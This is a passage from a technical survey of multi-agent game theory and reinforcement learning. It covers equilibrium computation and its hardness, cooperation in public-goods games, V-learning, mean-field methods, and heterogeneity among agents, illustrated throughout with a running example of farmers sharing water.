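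Someone still has to compute the cycle and the punishments. With two players this is easy, because finding the harshest punishment means solving a two-player zero-sum game, which a linear program can do. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, used this idea to find an equilibrium of any two-player repeated game in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. Their algorithm assumes that the players care about their average payoff over unlimited play, with no discounting, and it produces strategies that need only finite memory. Repetition makes the problem easier, since finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game played only once is PPAD-hard, and researchers believe that PPAD-hard problems have no efficient general algorithm.

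Munoz de Cote and Littman extended the result to two-player Markov games that restart from the same state each round. Their algorithm computes both security values, then treats the two players as one decision-maker maximizing a weighted sum of their rewards. It adjusts the weights until it finds the outcome that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. Threats of punishment hold the players to this outcome. The equilibrium is approximate because an exact one can require unlimited numerical precision.

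With three players, Borgs and colleagues proved that even approximating the minmax payoff closely is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient solution. Their proof turns a colouring puzzle into a game. Two punishers each name a point in a network and one of three colours. The victim scores if the punishers give one point two colours or two linked points the same colour, and also scores by guessing which point a particular punisher named. If the network has a valid colouring, in which no two linked points share a colour, the punishers can follow it and pick points at random, which holds the victim to 1/n on a network of n points. If it has none, the victim can always do slightly better. Computing the minmax payoff accurately would therefore show whether a network has a valid three-colouring, which is known to be an NP-hard problem.

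Borgs and colleagues used a second construction to show that an algorithm cannot always avoid this difficulty by looking for an equilibrium that does not need the harshest punishments. The construction adds a "kibitzer" to an ordinary two-player game. In each round, the kibitzer picks one of the two players and names another action the player could have taken. If that action would have earned the player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference.

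Each of the three players can guarantee itself at least zero, and their payoffs sum to zero, so each must get exactly zero in equilibrium. The original two players must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of their own game in every round, because otherwise the kibitzer could gain by naming a better action. Any method that finds an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game thus also finds one for the two-player game played once, and that problem is PPAD-hard.

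The hardness result holds for three or more players, even if every payoff is −1, 0 or 1. It applies to approximate equilibria with an error of up to 1/nᶜ, where n measures the size of the game and c is any fixed positive number. The gap between the discount factor and 1 may shrink as the game grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The strategies must run in polynomial time, but a player who deviates from them may use unlimited computing power.

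This result concerns the worst case, and players in the kibitzer game have nothing to gain by cooperating. In the farmers' public-goods game, the worst punishment is obviously for everyone else to stop contributing. More generally, Borgs and colleagues showed how to efficiently approximate minmax payoffs in games with a fixed number of actions where a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action, not on who they are. But computing the minmax payoff is still NP-hard in symmetric three-player games with many actions, so having identical players is not enough to make the problem easy.

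Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but challenge the conclusion. They argue that any limits on computing power should also apply to players who deviate. They therefore consider only deviations that a player can compute in polynomial time, and let players privately remember the results of earlier calculations. They also assume a fixed number of sufficiently patient players and secure public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only its recipient can read. Under these conditions, they can find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

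The players repeat an agreed sequence of actions. If one deviates, the others use their moves to announce encryption keys, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. One of these punishers then chooses a random number, encrypts it and sends it to the rest. The punishers use this number to generate identical instructions for every later round, and these instructions look random to the deviator. This gives them the equivalent of the two farmers' secret coin. Once the punishers can coordinate, a linear program can find the harshest punishment, as it can with two players.

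Punishing someone forever may reduce the punishers' own payoffs so much that they would rather stop. Halpern and colleagues therefore give a second version, with limited punishments and regular changes of encryption key, in which carrying out the threat is approximately a best response. Their method also works for large networks if each agent's payoff depends on only a limited number of neighbours. It requires everyone to see every move, and it fails if even one punisher passes the secret random number to the deviator.

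### Coalitions

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, but two agents might still gain by changing their policies together. When there are three agents, two can do this and leave out the third.

Suppose three farmers have 12 units of spare water to divide, and any two can outvote the third. They begin with 4 each. Two of them can agree to take 6 each and leave the third with nothing. The excluded farmer can then offer one of the pair 8 and keep 4, which leaves both better off. Two farmers can overturn any division this way, because some pair always has less than 12 between them. When only two farmers bargain, neither can find another partner, so each can only accept the deal or take what they could get alone.

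If any two farmers can take v units without the third, a division is stable only when every pair receives at least v. The three pairs' shares add up to 24 units, because each farmer's water is counted twice, so v can be at most 8. Below 8 there are many stable divisions, at exactly 8 only the equal division is stable, and above 8 there is none. Cooperative game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core.

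In the public-goods game, coalitions create a different problem. If two of three farmers contribute, each of them gains 0.067, while the third contributes nothing and gains 1.067. The pair still benefits from its agreement, but each farmer would prefer to be the one outside it. In a group of a hundred, a coalition needs at least 63 contributors before its members gain anything.

### How large groups can sustain cooperation

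Farmers who can identify the culprit can punish only that farmer while the others keep contributing. A fine of 1 deters withholding because it exceeds the 0.984 that a farmer in a group of a hundred saves by withholding. With one accident per season on average, the group collects about one fine per season. If imposing it costs 0.5 in total, the fine and that cost average 0.015 per farmer, far less than the 0.6 that each gains from full cooperation.

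This reply assumes that someone is willing to accept a loss to carry out the punishment. Each farmer would rather leave that to the others, so punishment is itself a public good. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, note that laboratory and field data show people punishing non-cooperators even in one-off encounters. In earlier evolutionary models, altruistic cooperation between unrelated individuals was stable only in small groups, which left such behaviour in larger groups unexplained. Their explanation relies on punishers giving up little when defectors are rare, while contributors give up the same amount however many others contribute.

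Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* raises a further problem, which is that a fine can enforce any rule, useful or not. If the farmers fined everyone who contributed, nobody would contribute, and that could be just as stable as everyone contributing.

Reputation can encourage cooperation because how an agent treats one partner affects how others treat it later. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, showed that selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two individuals never meet again. Members of a large group therefore don't need a repeated relationship with everyone else, but they must know how strangers have behaved and be able to refuse help to one person at a time. A farmer can refuse to lend one neighbour a digger, but cannot withhold a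 shared channel from that neighbour alone. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, notes that many reputation models assume groups that are large relative to the expected number of interactions, partly because this simplifies the analysis. Their results may therefore be less reliable for small groups that interact often, where direct reciprocity also operates.

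Contracts can remove the temptation to withhold. Suppose a hundred farmers draft an agreement that obliges every signatory to contribute but takes effect only if all of them sign. A farmer who refuses gets nothing because the agreement fails, while one who signs gets 0.6 if the others sign too. But if each farmer has a 1% chance of accidentally failing to sign, the agreement takes effect only 37% of the time.

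Requiring only 63 of the 100 signatures makes the agreement more robust but brings back free-riding. With exactly 63 signatories, nobody has a reason to leave or join, but each signatory gains only 0.008, while each of the 37 outsiders gains 1.008. A contract also needs an enforcer. As Barfuss and colleagues describe, an outside authority can use taxes and subsidies to make selfish actions less attractive, and can apply them to people who would never sign.

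Some games with special structure also avoid these computational problems. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, Kalogiannis and Panageas study agents on a network that can differ between states. Each agent chooses one action to use against all its neighbours, and its reward is the sum of the rewards from these two-player interactions. All the agents' rewards sum to zero, and in each state only one agent's action affects the next state. In these games, the time needed to compute an approximate Nash equilibrium grows only polynomially with the number of agents, states and actions.

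The method starts with a coarse correlated equilibrium, which existing algorithms can find efficiently. This is a joint plan, possibly coordinated by a shared random signal, that no agent gains by rejecting before it sees the signal. In the games the method covers, unlike in most games, the agents can then discard the signal. Each agent randomizes on its own, with the same frequencies as in the joint plan, and the result is still an approximate Nash equilibrium.

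This works because an agent's reward adds up the separate effects of its neighbours, so it makes no difference whether those neighbours coordinate. The water thief is different, because he loses only when two farmers act together. Kalogiannis and Panageas show that the result also fails if two or more agents jointly control transitions between states. These games avoid the computational difficulty of larger groups, but their total reward is always zero, so no outcome is better for everyone than another. They therefore do not show how a whole group can overcome a social dilemma.

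### Learners that influence one another

Agents that learn together also affect what the others learn. A learning-aware agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on the others' later behaviour. Many standard learning methods ignore that effect. They are designed to minimize external regret, the difference between what the best fixed action would have earned and what the learner actually earned, assuming everyone else would have made the same moves in both cases. But a partner who plays tit-for-tat would have responded to that fixed action with different moves.

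*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows how this omission lowers rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two learners that minimize external regret end up defecting and receive an average reward of 0.2 per round, while two tit-for-tat players average 0.6. The paper proposes a different measure, which compares the learner's reward with what another policy would have received once the other agents had responded to it. Two tit-for-tat players do well by that measure.

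The definition covers any number of players, but it needs restrictions on how they behave. Otherwise, in the worst case, a learner's average regret never falls to zero, because the others can react completely differently to nearly identical histories. Liu and colleagues therefore require players to behave similarly after similar histories. When all players can minimize the new regret, or a simplified version of it, they can learn certain subgame perfect equilibria. In experiments, this led to more cooperative results in games such as stag hunt, where hunting the larger prey succeeds only if others join in. The prisoner's dilemma example has only two players, so it is not evidence that the advantage holds in larger groups.

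Someone who deploys a learning agent may also want to know whether a different learning algorithm would do better against the others. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) require the algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium, so that switching to another becomes irrational after polynomial time. They prove that such algorithms exist for repeated games with perfect monitoring, including a version that maximizes the players' total payoff. Under imperfect monitoring, such an equilibrium does not always exist.

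Borgs and colleagues conclude that if PPAD-hard problems have no efficient solution, no efficient general-purpose learning algorithm for groups of three or more is always a best response when everyone else uses it. Like their hardness result, this conclusion assumes that a deviator can have unlimited computing power, so the objection of Halpern and colleagues applies to both.

Learning-aware agents may face another difficulty in the public-goods game. In a pair, an agent can teach its partner to contribute by making its own contribution conditional, because withdrawing it lowers the partner's payoff by 0.8, while the partner gains only 0.2 by withholding. In a group of a hundred, withdrawing the contribution lowers each learner's payoff by only 0.016, while a learner gains 0.984 by withholding. An agent that can impose a fine of 1 on a particular learner has the same influence over that learner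 in a group of any size.

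## Computing and learning behaviour for large numbers of agents

The public-goods game with a hundred farmers was easy to analyse because one formula gave every farmer's payoff. Without such a formula, a modeller has to specify the outcome of every joint action. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have 9,765,625 (5¹⁰).

### Memory, planning and learning

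For each of the ten agents, a table of Q-values for joint actions needs 9,765,625 entries per state, while the agent's own policy needs only five probabilities per state.

Planning means computing policies when the rules of the game are known. In a game with ten agents and five actions each, an agent would have to average over the 1,953,125 combinations of actions the other nine might take to find the expected payoff of one action. Some planning algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the game, but their running time can still grow exponentially with the number of agents if the game's description does.

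When the rules are unknown, the agents have to learn from samples of play. They would need almost ten million rounds to try every joint action once in a single state, but each agent can try all five of its own actions in five rounds. An algorithm can therefore avoid needing a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of agents, if each agent can learn enough from its own actions while the other nine keep changing theirs.

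### V-learning

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is possible. The agents play repeated episodes of H steps. They all see the state, but each needs to observe only its own actions and rewards. For every state and step, an agent stores a policy, a visit count and V, its estimate of the reward still to come, but nothing about joint actions.

1. Each agent starts with the highest possible V for every state and chooses its actions uniformly at random.
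2. When it reaches a state, it acts on its current policy, then observes its reward and the next state.
3. It moves its estimate for the state towards the reward plus the next state's V, with a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate. The t-th visit gets a weight of (H + 1)/(H + t).
4. It passes the result to a bandit algorithm, which updates the policy for that state and step.

With ten steps per episode, the hundredth visit has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a plain average. Older results therefore count for less, which helps because they were based on poorer estimates of what would happen next.

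The bandit algorithm makes the joint-action table unnecessary because it chooses repeatedly among a few options and needs only the reward for the option it chose. Jin and colleagues use an adversarial bandit algorithm, which allows rewards to change in any way, including because other agents are learning. It keeps external regret low, so the agent does almost as well in a given state as it would have with the best fixed action.

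V-learning finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, A is the largest number of actions available to any agent, and ε is the most any agent could gain by rejecting the equilibrium's joint plan. The number of episodes grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. An earlier centralised method needed about H⁴S²/ε² episodes multiplied by the number of joint actions. For a game with two states, ten steps and five actions per agent, the two formulas give the same number of episodes with two agents, but with ten agents the earlier method's formula gives 390,625 times as many as V-learning's.

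Two further papers extend this work. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, replace the table of states with a separate linear approximation for each agent, and the number of samples needed still grows only polynomially with the complexity of each agent's approximation. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) presents a self-play algorithm whose error after T rounds is on the order of (log T)/T.

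### What the agents give up

These methods do not find Nash equilibria in games with many players and mixed motives. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) notes that learning a Nash equilibrium in such games can take a number of samples exponential in the number of players. A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to find because it places weaker conditions on the agents' incentives.

Suppose two farmers can each repair the upper gate, repair the lower gate or stay at home. They earn 3 each if they work at the same gate and nothing if they work at different gates. A farmer who works while the other stays at home earns 1, and staying at home earns 0. A shared signal sends both to the upper gate, both to the lower gate or both home, each a third of the time. Following the signal earns 2 on average, while always going to the upper gate earns 4/3. Neither farmer gains by deciding in advance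 to ignore the signal, so the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a farmer told to stay at home knows that the other is at home too, and would earn 1 by going to work. The plan works only if the farmers commit to it before they see the signal.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the agents may still all end up defecting.

V-learning also produces an awkward plan. The agents learn separately, but to carry out the plan they need a shared random seed. The seed first picks a past training episode. At each step, the agents use the seed to pick an earlier visit to the current state, play the policies they had at that time, and continue from that episode. They must therefore store their policies from all of training. The memory this takes grows only linearly with the number of agents, but the agents' behaviour depends on which states they have already passed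 through.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, designed an algorithm called SPoCMAR to remove this dependence on earlier states. Its plan uses only the current state and the step number. The agents build it backwards from the last step of the episode:

1. They use plans saved from earlier stages, along with random play, to reach as many states as possible at the step they are working on.
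2. They run bandit algorithms in those states, while holding their value estimates for later steps fixed.
3. The joint actions they played in a state become the plan for that state and step, with each equally likely, and the average results become its value.
4. Once they have worked back to the first step, they run the whole plan to see which states it reaches. If it often reaches one that earlier plans missed, they save it as a route to that state and begin another stage. Otherwise they stop.

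States that the agents have not yet learned to reach keep the highest possible value, which encourages the agents to look for them.

The guarantee requires about H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes, again with no factor for the number of agents. In the ten-step, two-state game with ε = 0.1, that is four million times the V-learning figure. Both figures are upper limits, so the difference in practice may be much smaller. SPoCMAR also needs shared random numbers throughout learning, while V-learning needs them only when the agents carry out the plan.

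Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, studied agents that share no random numbers and cannot communicate. Such agents play a separate set of policies in each episode, and the aim is for an even mixture of these sets to form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Assuming that the hardest PPAD problems take exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a mixture with only polynomially many sets and an error that shrinks polynomially as the game grows. This holds even for a central computer that knows the whole game. V-learning avoids this obstacle because its agents share a random seed, which lets them switch together to the policies from a different past episode at every step.

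Yorulmaz and colleagues also give an algorithm for these independent learners. In a game with H steps, its error after T episodes is of the order T^(−3/(3H+1)), even if each agent learns after every episode exactly what its actions were worth. Halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes in a one-step game, but about 1,290 times as many in a ten-step game. Discounting slows this growth because distant steps hardly matter. With a fixed discount factor, the number of episodes needed to reach an error of ε grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε but more slowly than an exponential.

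### Why two players can already be too many

SPoCMAR's plan can include different instructions for the farmers about the same silt in season 3 and season 30. For a discounted game, Daskalakis and colleagues plan about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 46 steps, each with its own set of instructions, whereas a stationary plan would need only one set.

Finding a stationary plan is hard, however. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2, under any of these conditions:

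| Where no player may gain by rejecting the plan | Error allowed | Unproved conjecture needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From every state | A small constant | None |
| On average over the starting states | A constant divided by the number of states | None |
| On average over the starting states | A small constant | "PCP for PPAD" |

The conjecture says that a certain PPAD-hard circuit puzzle remains PPAD-hard even if a solution may break a small fraction of its rules.

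The proof turns such a puzzle into a game. Each state has one active player with two actions, and the probability of choosing the second action represents a number in the circuit. Rewards and transitions give the players reason to choose probabilities that satisfy the circuit's rules. The circuit can contain loops, so a probability may depend indirectly on itself. Letting the players' choices depend on the step number breaks these loops, because an algorithm can compute the choices for the last step first and work backwards. When the game is known, this calculation finds a non-stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

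Only one player acts in each state of these games, so there are no simultaneous actions for a shared signal to coordinate. Coarse correlated equilibria therefore coincide with Nash equilibria, and the difficulty of computing them might have come entirely from the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* by studying games in which correlated plans need not reduce to Nash equilibria. In those games, every player can affect rewards but only one controls the transitions, as if the upstream farmer alone determined the condition of the channel.

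The problem is still PPAD-complete with two players, two actions each and any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16 and below 1. If the plan must be stable from every state, the problem is hard even when a small constant error is allowed. If the plan must be stable only on average over the starting states, the result holds when the allowed error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game, or for a constant error under a version of the same conjecture.

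Farina and colleagues also identify two easier problems. If one player controls only the transitions and the others control only the rewards, a polynomial-time method exists. The players can also learn efficiently if they can draw one random seed at the start and use it to choose stationary policies for the whole game. The hard case requires the shared signal to be redrawn on every visit to a state.

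These results show that some of the difficulty comes from mixed motives rather than the number of agents. If two players share a reward, a central planner can treat the game as a Markov decision process over joint actions, as Garrido-Merchán explains. With two actions each, there are only four joint actions per state, and standard methods find an optimal stationary policy. Efficient methods also exist for two-player zero-sum games. Changing only the rewards can therefore make an easy problem hard. However, a shared reward does not reduce the number of joint actions, which is 9,765,625 for ten agents with five actions each. Garrido-Merchán also warns that the planner's solution does not settle which of several equally good joint actions separate agents should choose.

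### Counting agents instead of listing them

The number of samples V-learning needs is proportional to the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each of a hundred farms can be dry, damp or flooded, they have 3¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

If the farms are interchangeable, all that matters is how many are in each condition. There are 102 × 101/2 = 5,151 ways to divide a hundred farms among three conditions. A mean-field model uses this description of the population. For N agents, the mean field is

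z(s) = (number of agents in local state s)/N,

and each agent's next state and reward depend only on its own state, its own action and z.

In *Mean-field games among teams*, Subramanian, Kumar and Mahajan (2023) replace the list of agents' states with counts of how many agents in each team are in each state. This is exact when the agents within a team are interchangeable. They also approximate each team as infinitely large, which makes the equilibrium easier to compute. Teams can have different goals, and in equilibrium no team can gain by switching all its members to another policy. They require every member of a team to use the same policy, and acknowledge that this can make the team perform worse.

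Counting requires a lot of computation when each agent has many local states. With ten conditions instead of three, a hundred farms have about 4.3 trillion possible counts.

The error from assuming an infinite population usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If each farm floods independently with probability 0.5, the flooded share typically differs from a half by about 0.05 among a hundred farms and 0.005 among ten thousand. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions and Online Opponent Modeling* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) gives a guarantee of this kind for two opposed teams of identical agents, with N as the size of the smaller team. If a team uses its best shared policy, its worst-case result is within an error of order 1/√N of the best it could get with any policies. This holds even if the opponents all use different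 policies.

The guarantee requires finite sets of states and actions, and a small change in the population must cause only a proportionally small change in transitions and rewards. Suppose instead that the farmers share a prize if at least half the farms flood. If each farm floods with probability 0.5, an infinite population always wins, but a hundred farms win only 54% of the time and ten thousand win 50.4%. The approximation therefore gets worse as the population grows.

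### Sampling a few agents and training large teams

Even counting the whole population can take too much communication. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, Anand and Karmarkar (2026) study a team with a shared reward, made up of one global agent, such as a coordinator, and n identical local agents, such as robots. The coordinator sees only k robots at a time, and each robot sees only its own state and the coordinator's.

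The method alternates between training the coordinator and training the robots. The coordinator learns a good response to the robots' fixed policy in a small system of k robots. Then the coordinator's policy is held fixed while one representative robot learns a response that all the robots adopt. Each substantial improvement raises the same shared reward, so the process cannot cycle as the players do in the keep-or-send game.

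Anand and Karmarkar prove that, with high probability, this leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order 1/√k, ignoring logarithmic factors. As in an opinion poll, accuracy depends on the size of the sample, not the population. If k grows in proportion to log n, the number of training samples grows only as a power of log n. But the error then falls very slowly, and halving it requires sampling four times as many robots.

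The robots in this model never affect one another directly. The equilibrium may be only a local optimum, where neither side can improve the result alone but a joint change would. Anand and Karmarkar present their simulations of multi-robot control as support for the theory.

Jeloka and colleagues' algorithm, MF-MAPPO, trains two opposed teams at once. Each team has one network that chooses actions and another that estimates how well the team is doing. The estimating network receives only the two teams' population distributions, so its input does not grow when a team gains members. The action network also receives the state of the agent whose action it is choosing, so agents with the same policy can behave differently when they are in different places.

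Jeloka and colleagues tested the algorithm on battles between attackers and defenders and on population versions of rock-paper-scissors, some with known solutions. It outperformed existing methods, including an earlier mean-field algorithm for team games. They trained it in simulators with finite populations and intend it for deployment with thousands of agents. The agents cooperated only with teammates, who all shared a reward, so these tests do not show whether mean-field learning can resolve a social dilemma.

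### When one agent matters more than its share

Suppose one of the hundred farms controls the headgate, and nobody gets water unless its farmer opens it. The counts are "one gate open, 99 closed" whether the open gate is the headgate or any other, but everyone gets water if it is the headgate and nobody does otherwise. No policy based only on the counts can respond correctly in all these cases, and adding more ordinary farms would not change that.

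The modeller can fix this by tracking the headgate farm separately. With three conditions per farm, the other 99 have 5,050 possible combinations of counts, and combining these with the headgate farm's three conditions gives 15,150 states. Anand and Karmarkar's global agent has a similar separate role. Tracking an agent separately works only if the modeller knows in advance which agent is pivotal.

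The same method can represent different kinds of agent. Subramanian and colleagues note that an agent's type can be a fixed part of its local state. The cost depends on how many types there are:

| Types of farm | Farms of each type | Possible population states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 5,151 |
| 2 | 50 | 1,758,276 |
| 10 | 10 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 1 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

Mean-field models can handle large populations because they assume that agents are alike or fall into a few classes. If every agent is different, as in a population of dissimilar farms, the models no longer reduce the computation.

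Mean-field models can also miss ways of sustaining cooperation. As the number of players in a standard mean-field game grows, each player's influence on the others becomes negligible. But the group version of grim trigger relies on everyone reacting to a single missing contribution. In an infinite population, one missing contribution does not change the share of contributors, so nobody reacts, each farmer does better by withholding, and the model would predict that nobody contributes. That prediction is wrong for a hundred patient farmers who never make mistakes, because grim trigger can keep them contributing. If one contribution in a hundred fails by accident, the model is right that grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation.

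### Few neighbours

Another way to limit the computation is to assume that each agent affects only a few others. In a graphical game, each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours on a network. If a hundred farms lie in a row, each affected only by the farms next to it, and every farmer has five possible actions, each farmer's payoff table needs at most 5³ = 125 entries. The hundred tables together have at most 12,500 entries, whereas a table covering every joint action would have 5¹⁰⁰.

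The farms can all be different, and farmers can still identify and retaliate against a neighbour who shirks. But over many seasons, effects can spread beyond immediate neighbours. If they travel one farm per season and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action 50 farms away can change a farmer's discounted total reward by at most γ⁵⁰/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 this is about 0.05 out of a maximum of 10, so a modeller can ignore distant farms with little error. For γ = 0.99 it is about 60 out of 100, so ignoring them could cause a large error.

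Equilibria can be hard to find even when a game has a compact description. Earlier researchers had proved that computing Nash equilibria in graphical games is PPAD-hard, and Daskalakis and colleagues used similar constructions in their proof for two players. When all the farms draw on one shared pool, every farmer affects every other, so the assumption of few neighbours fails. If only the total amount taken matters, the modeller can track that total instead, even if the farmers differ in other ways.

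## Agents that differ in abilities, habits and preferences

A model can count agents instead of listing them if they are alike or fall into a few classes. Real participants often differ more than that. One farmer owns a digger and another a spade. Two farmers with the same tools may see different stretches of the channel, want different things from it, or have learned different habits. These differences affect cooperation in different ways, so it helps to separate them before deciding which ones a model should include.

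### Five kinds of difference

Researchers call differences between agents heterogeneity. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) defines five kinds, using a partially observable stochastic game in which each agent has its own part of the state, such as its position or the condition of its farm.

| Kind | What differs | Two farmers who differ in this way |
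| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | What each agent can see of the world | One sees the silt and the other does not |
| Response | How the world changes the agent's own state | The same storm floods one farm and spares the other |
| Effect | How the agent changes the rest of the world | One clears the channel with a digger, the other with a spade |
| Objective | The reward function | One wants a large harvest, the other plans to sell up |
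| Policy | What the agent does when it sees a given thing | One always works when the channel is silted, the other tosses a coin |

The first four belong to the environment, while a policy is something the agent learns. Under the formal definitions, two agents differ in a given respect if they have different sets of states, observations or actions to work with, or if there is even one situation in which they see, do or receive something different. By that standard almost any two agents differ, so Hu and colleagues also measure the size of the difference:

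d(i, j) = ∫ D[Fᵢ(·|x), Fⱼ(·|x)] p(x) dx.

F is the function that defines the kind of difference, such as the policy or the reward function. D is the gap between the two agents' probability distributions in situation x, and p(x) is how often that situation comes up.

Suppose two farmers behave identically when the channel is clear, but when it is silted one works 90% of the time and the other 40%, a gap of 0.5. The distance between their policies is 0.05 if the channel is silted in 10% of seasons and 0.3 if it is silted in 60%, even though the policies themselves are the same in both cases. The measure therefore depends on the environment as well as the agents, and it ignores differences in situations that never occur. Hu and colleagues use situations from the agents' training, so two agents with a distance of zero might still behave differently in an emergency that training did not include.

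When the formulas for F are unknown, as they often are in practice, Hu and colleagues train a neural network to predict what happens to each agent, given the situation and the agent's number. They then compare the network's internal summaries of the agents. This method can also combine several kinds of difference in one score, but two identical agents then no longer get a distance of exactly zero. In a test with two groups of two agents, the distances within a group were still much smaller than between groups, and the gap between groups widened as the experimenters added more kinds of difference.

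### One network for every agent

Many multi-agent learning systems use a single neural network to control all the agents, a technique called parameter sharing. The network takes in each agent's observations separately and outputs an action for that agent. A network shared by thirty agents gets thirty agents' worth of experience from each step of play, whereas separate networks would each get only one agent's.

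A shared network works poorly when agents with the same observations need to do different things. Suppose n farmers must fill n roles, one at each gate, and they all see the same thing. The network gives every farmer the same probabilities of choosing each role. They are most likely to fill all the roles when each role is equally likely, and even then the probability is only n!/nⁿ, which no amount of training can improve.

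| Farmers and roles | Chance of filling every role at once | Average attempts if everyone chooses again after a failure | Average attempts if a farmer alone in a role keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 26 | 3.5 |

The simplest remedy is to add a label to each agent's observations that identifies the agent. The network can then learn that farmer 1 takes the upper gate and farmer 2 the lower, so the agents fill every role on the first attempt. It also still learns from every agent's experience. Training a separate policy for each agent also solves the problem, but each policy then learns only from its own agent's experience.

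The last column shows a remedy that needs neither labels nor separate networks. The farmers choose gates at random and see who went where. On each new attempt, anyone who was alone at a gate stays there, and the others choose among the remaining gates. All the farmers follow the same rule, but after the first attempt they no longer see the same thing, because some are alone and others are not. This works only if they can try more than once and can see one another's choices.

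The farmers in the role problem have the same observations, tools and rewards, but they still need different policies because the job has several parts. This also complicates Hu and colleagues' claim that policies differ because differences in the agents' environment make a division of labour necessary.

### When a team gains from specialists

Whether team members need different policies depends on how the team's reward combines their efforts. Suppose two farmers each have one day to divide between two gates, and both receive the same reward. The table compares the best reward they can get by following the same plan with the reward they get if each takes a different gate.

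| What the team receives | Same plan | One gate each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total days worked at both gates | 2 | 2 |
| Total days worked at the gate that got less attention | 1 | 1 |
| Longest spell by one farmer at the gate that got less, because nobody can take over a half-finished job | 0.5 | 1 |
| Days when both farmers work at the same gate, because the gates are too heavy for one | 1 | 0 |

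Specialists help only in the third case. In the second case both gates need attention, but two farmers who each spend half the day at each gate do as well as two specialists. In the fourth case specialising ruins the result.

Hu and colleagues tested HetDPS, an algorithm that determines during training which agents should share a network. It periodically measures the distances between agents, groups similar agents and gives each group one network. When the groups change, it matches the new groups to the old ones so that agents can inherit what earlier networks learned. Nobody has to specify the number of groups in advance.

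In one set of tests, 15 or 30 agents of three or five colours had to move to landmarks of their own colour and form tight groups there. The measured distances closely matched the colours. HetDPS did at least about as well as every other sharing method on all four versions of the task, and its results were nearly the same whether it regrouped the agents every 20 updates or every 2,000.

The more informative tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of learning units fights a team that the game controls. In two of the battles, the learning team had two Marauders, seven Marines and a Medivac. In the easier battle, the units' policies became more similar despite their different abilities, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a way to make training more efficient. In the harder battle, the measured differences closely matched the three unit types. In other battles, units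 that were all of one type still developed different roles.

This supports the common objection to research on diversity that many tasks do not reward it. Units of different types may not need different policies, and an easy battle may hide the benefit of specialists.

Training with HetDPS ran at 71% of the speed of training with one shared network, because measuring the distances takes time. Separate networks ran at 95% of the shared network's speed, but each had less experience to learn from. HetDPS also compares every pair of agents, so the number of comparisons rises from 435 for thirty agents to 499,500 for a thousand. A modeller with a very large population would need a rough idea of the groups beforehand.

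### Changing one policy at a time

Agents with separate policies can undo one another's improvements. Suppose a team of two farmers gets a reward of 1 if exactly one goes to the headgate, 0 if neither goes and −1 if both go and get in each other's way. At the moment neither goes. Each farmer calculates that going would raise the reward from 0 to 1, so both start going, and the reward falls to −1.

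Heterogeneous-agent trust-region learning avoids this by having the agents update in turn. The first farmer decides to go. The second calculates the value of going given the first farmer's new policy, finds that it would do harm, and stays at home. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general method for agents that share a reward:

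1. Put the agents in a random order.
2. For each agent in turn, estimate its advantage for each action. This is how much more reward the team would expect if the agent took that action instead of following its old policy, given the new policies of the agents earlier in the order and the old policies of those still to come.
3. Choose the policy with the highest expected advantage, minus a penalty for moving far from the old policy.
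4. Once every agent has had a turn, collect new experience and draw a new order.

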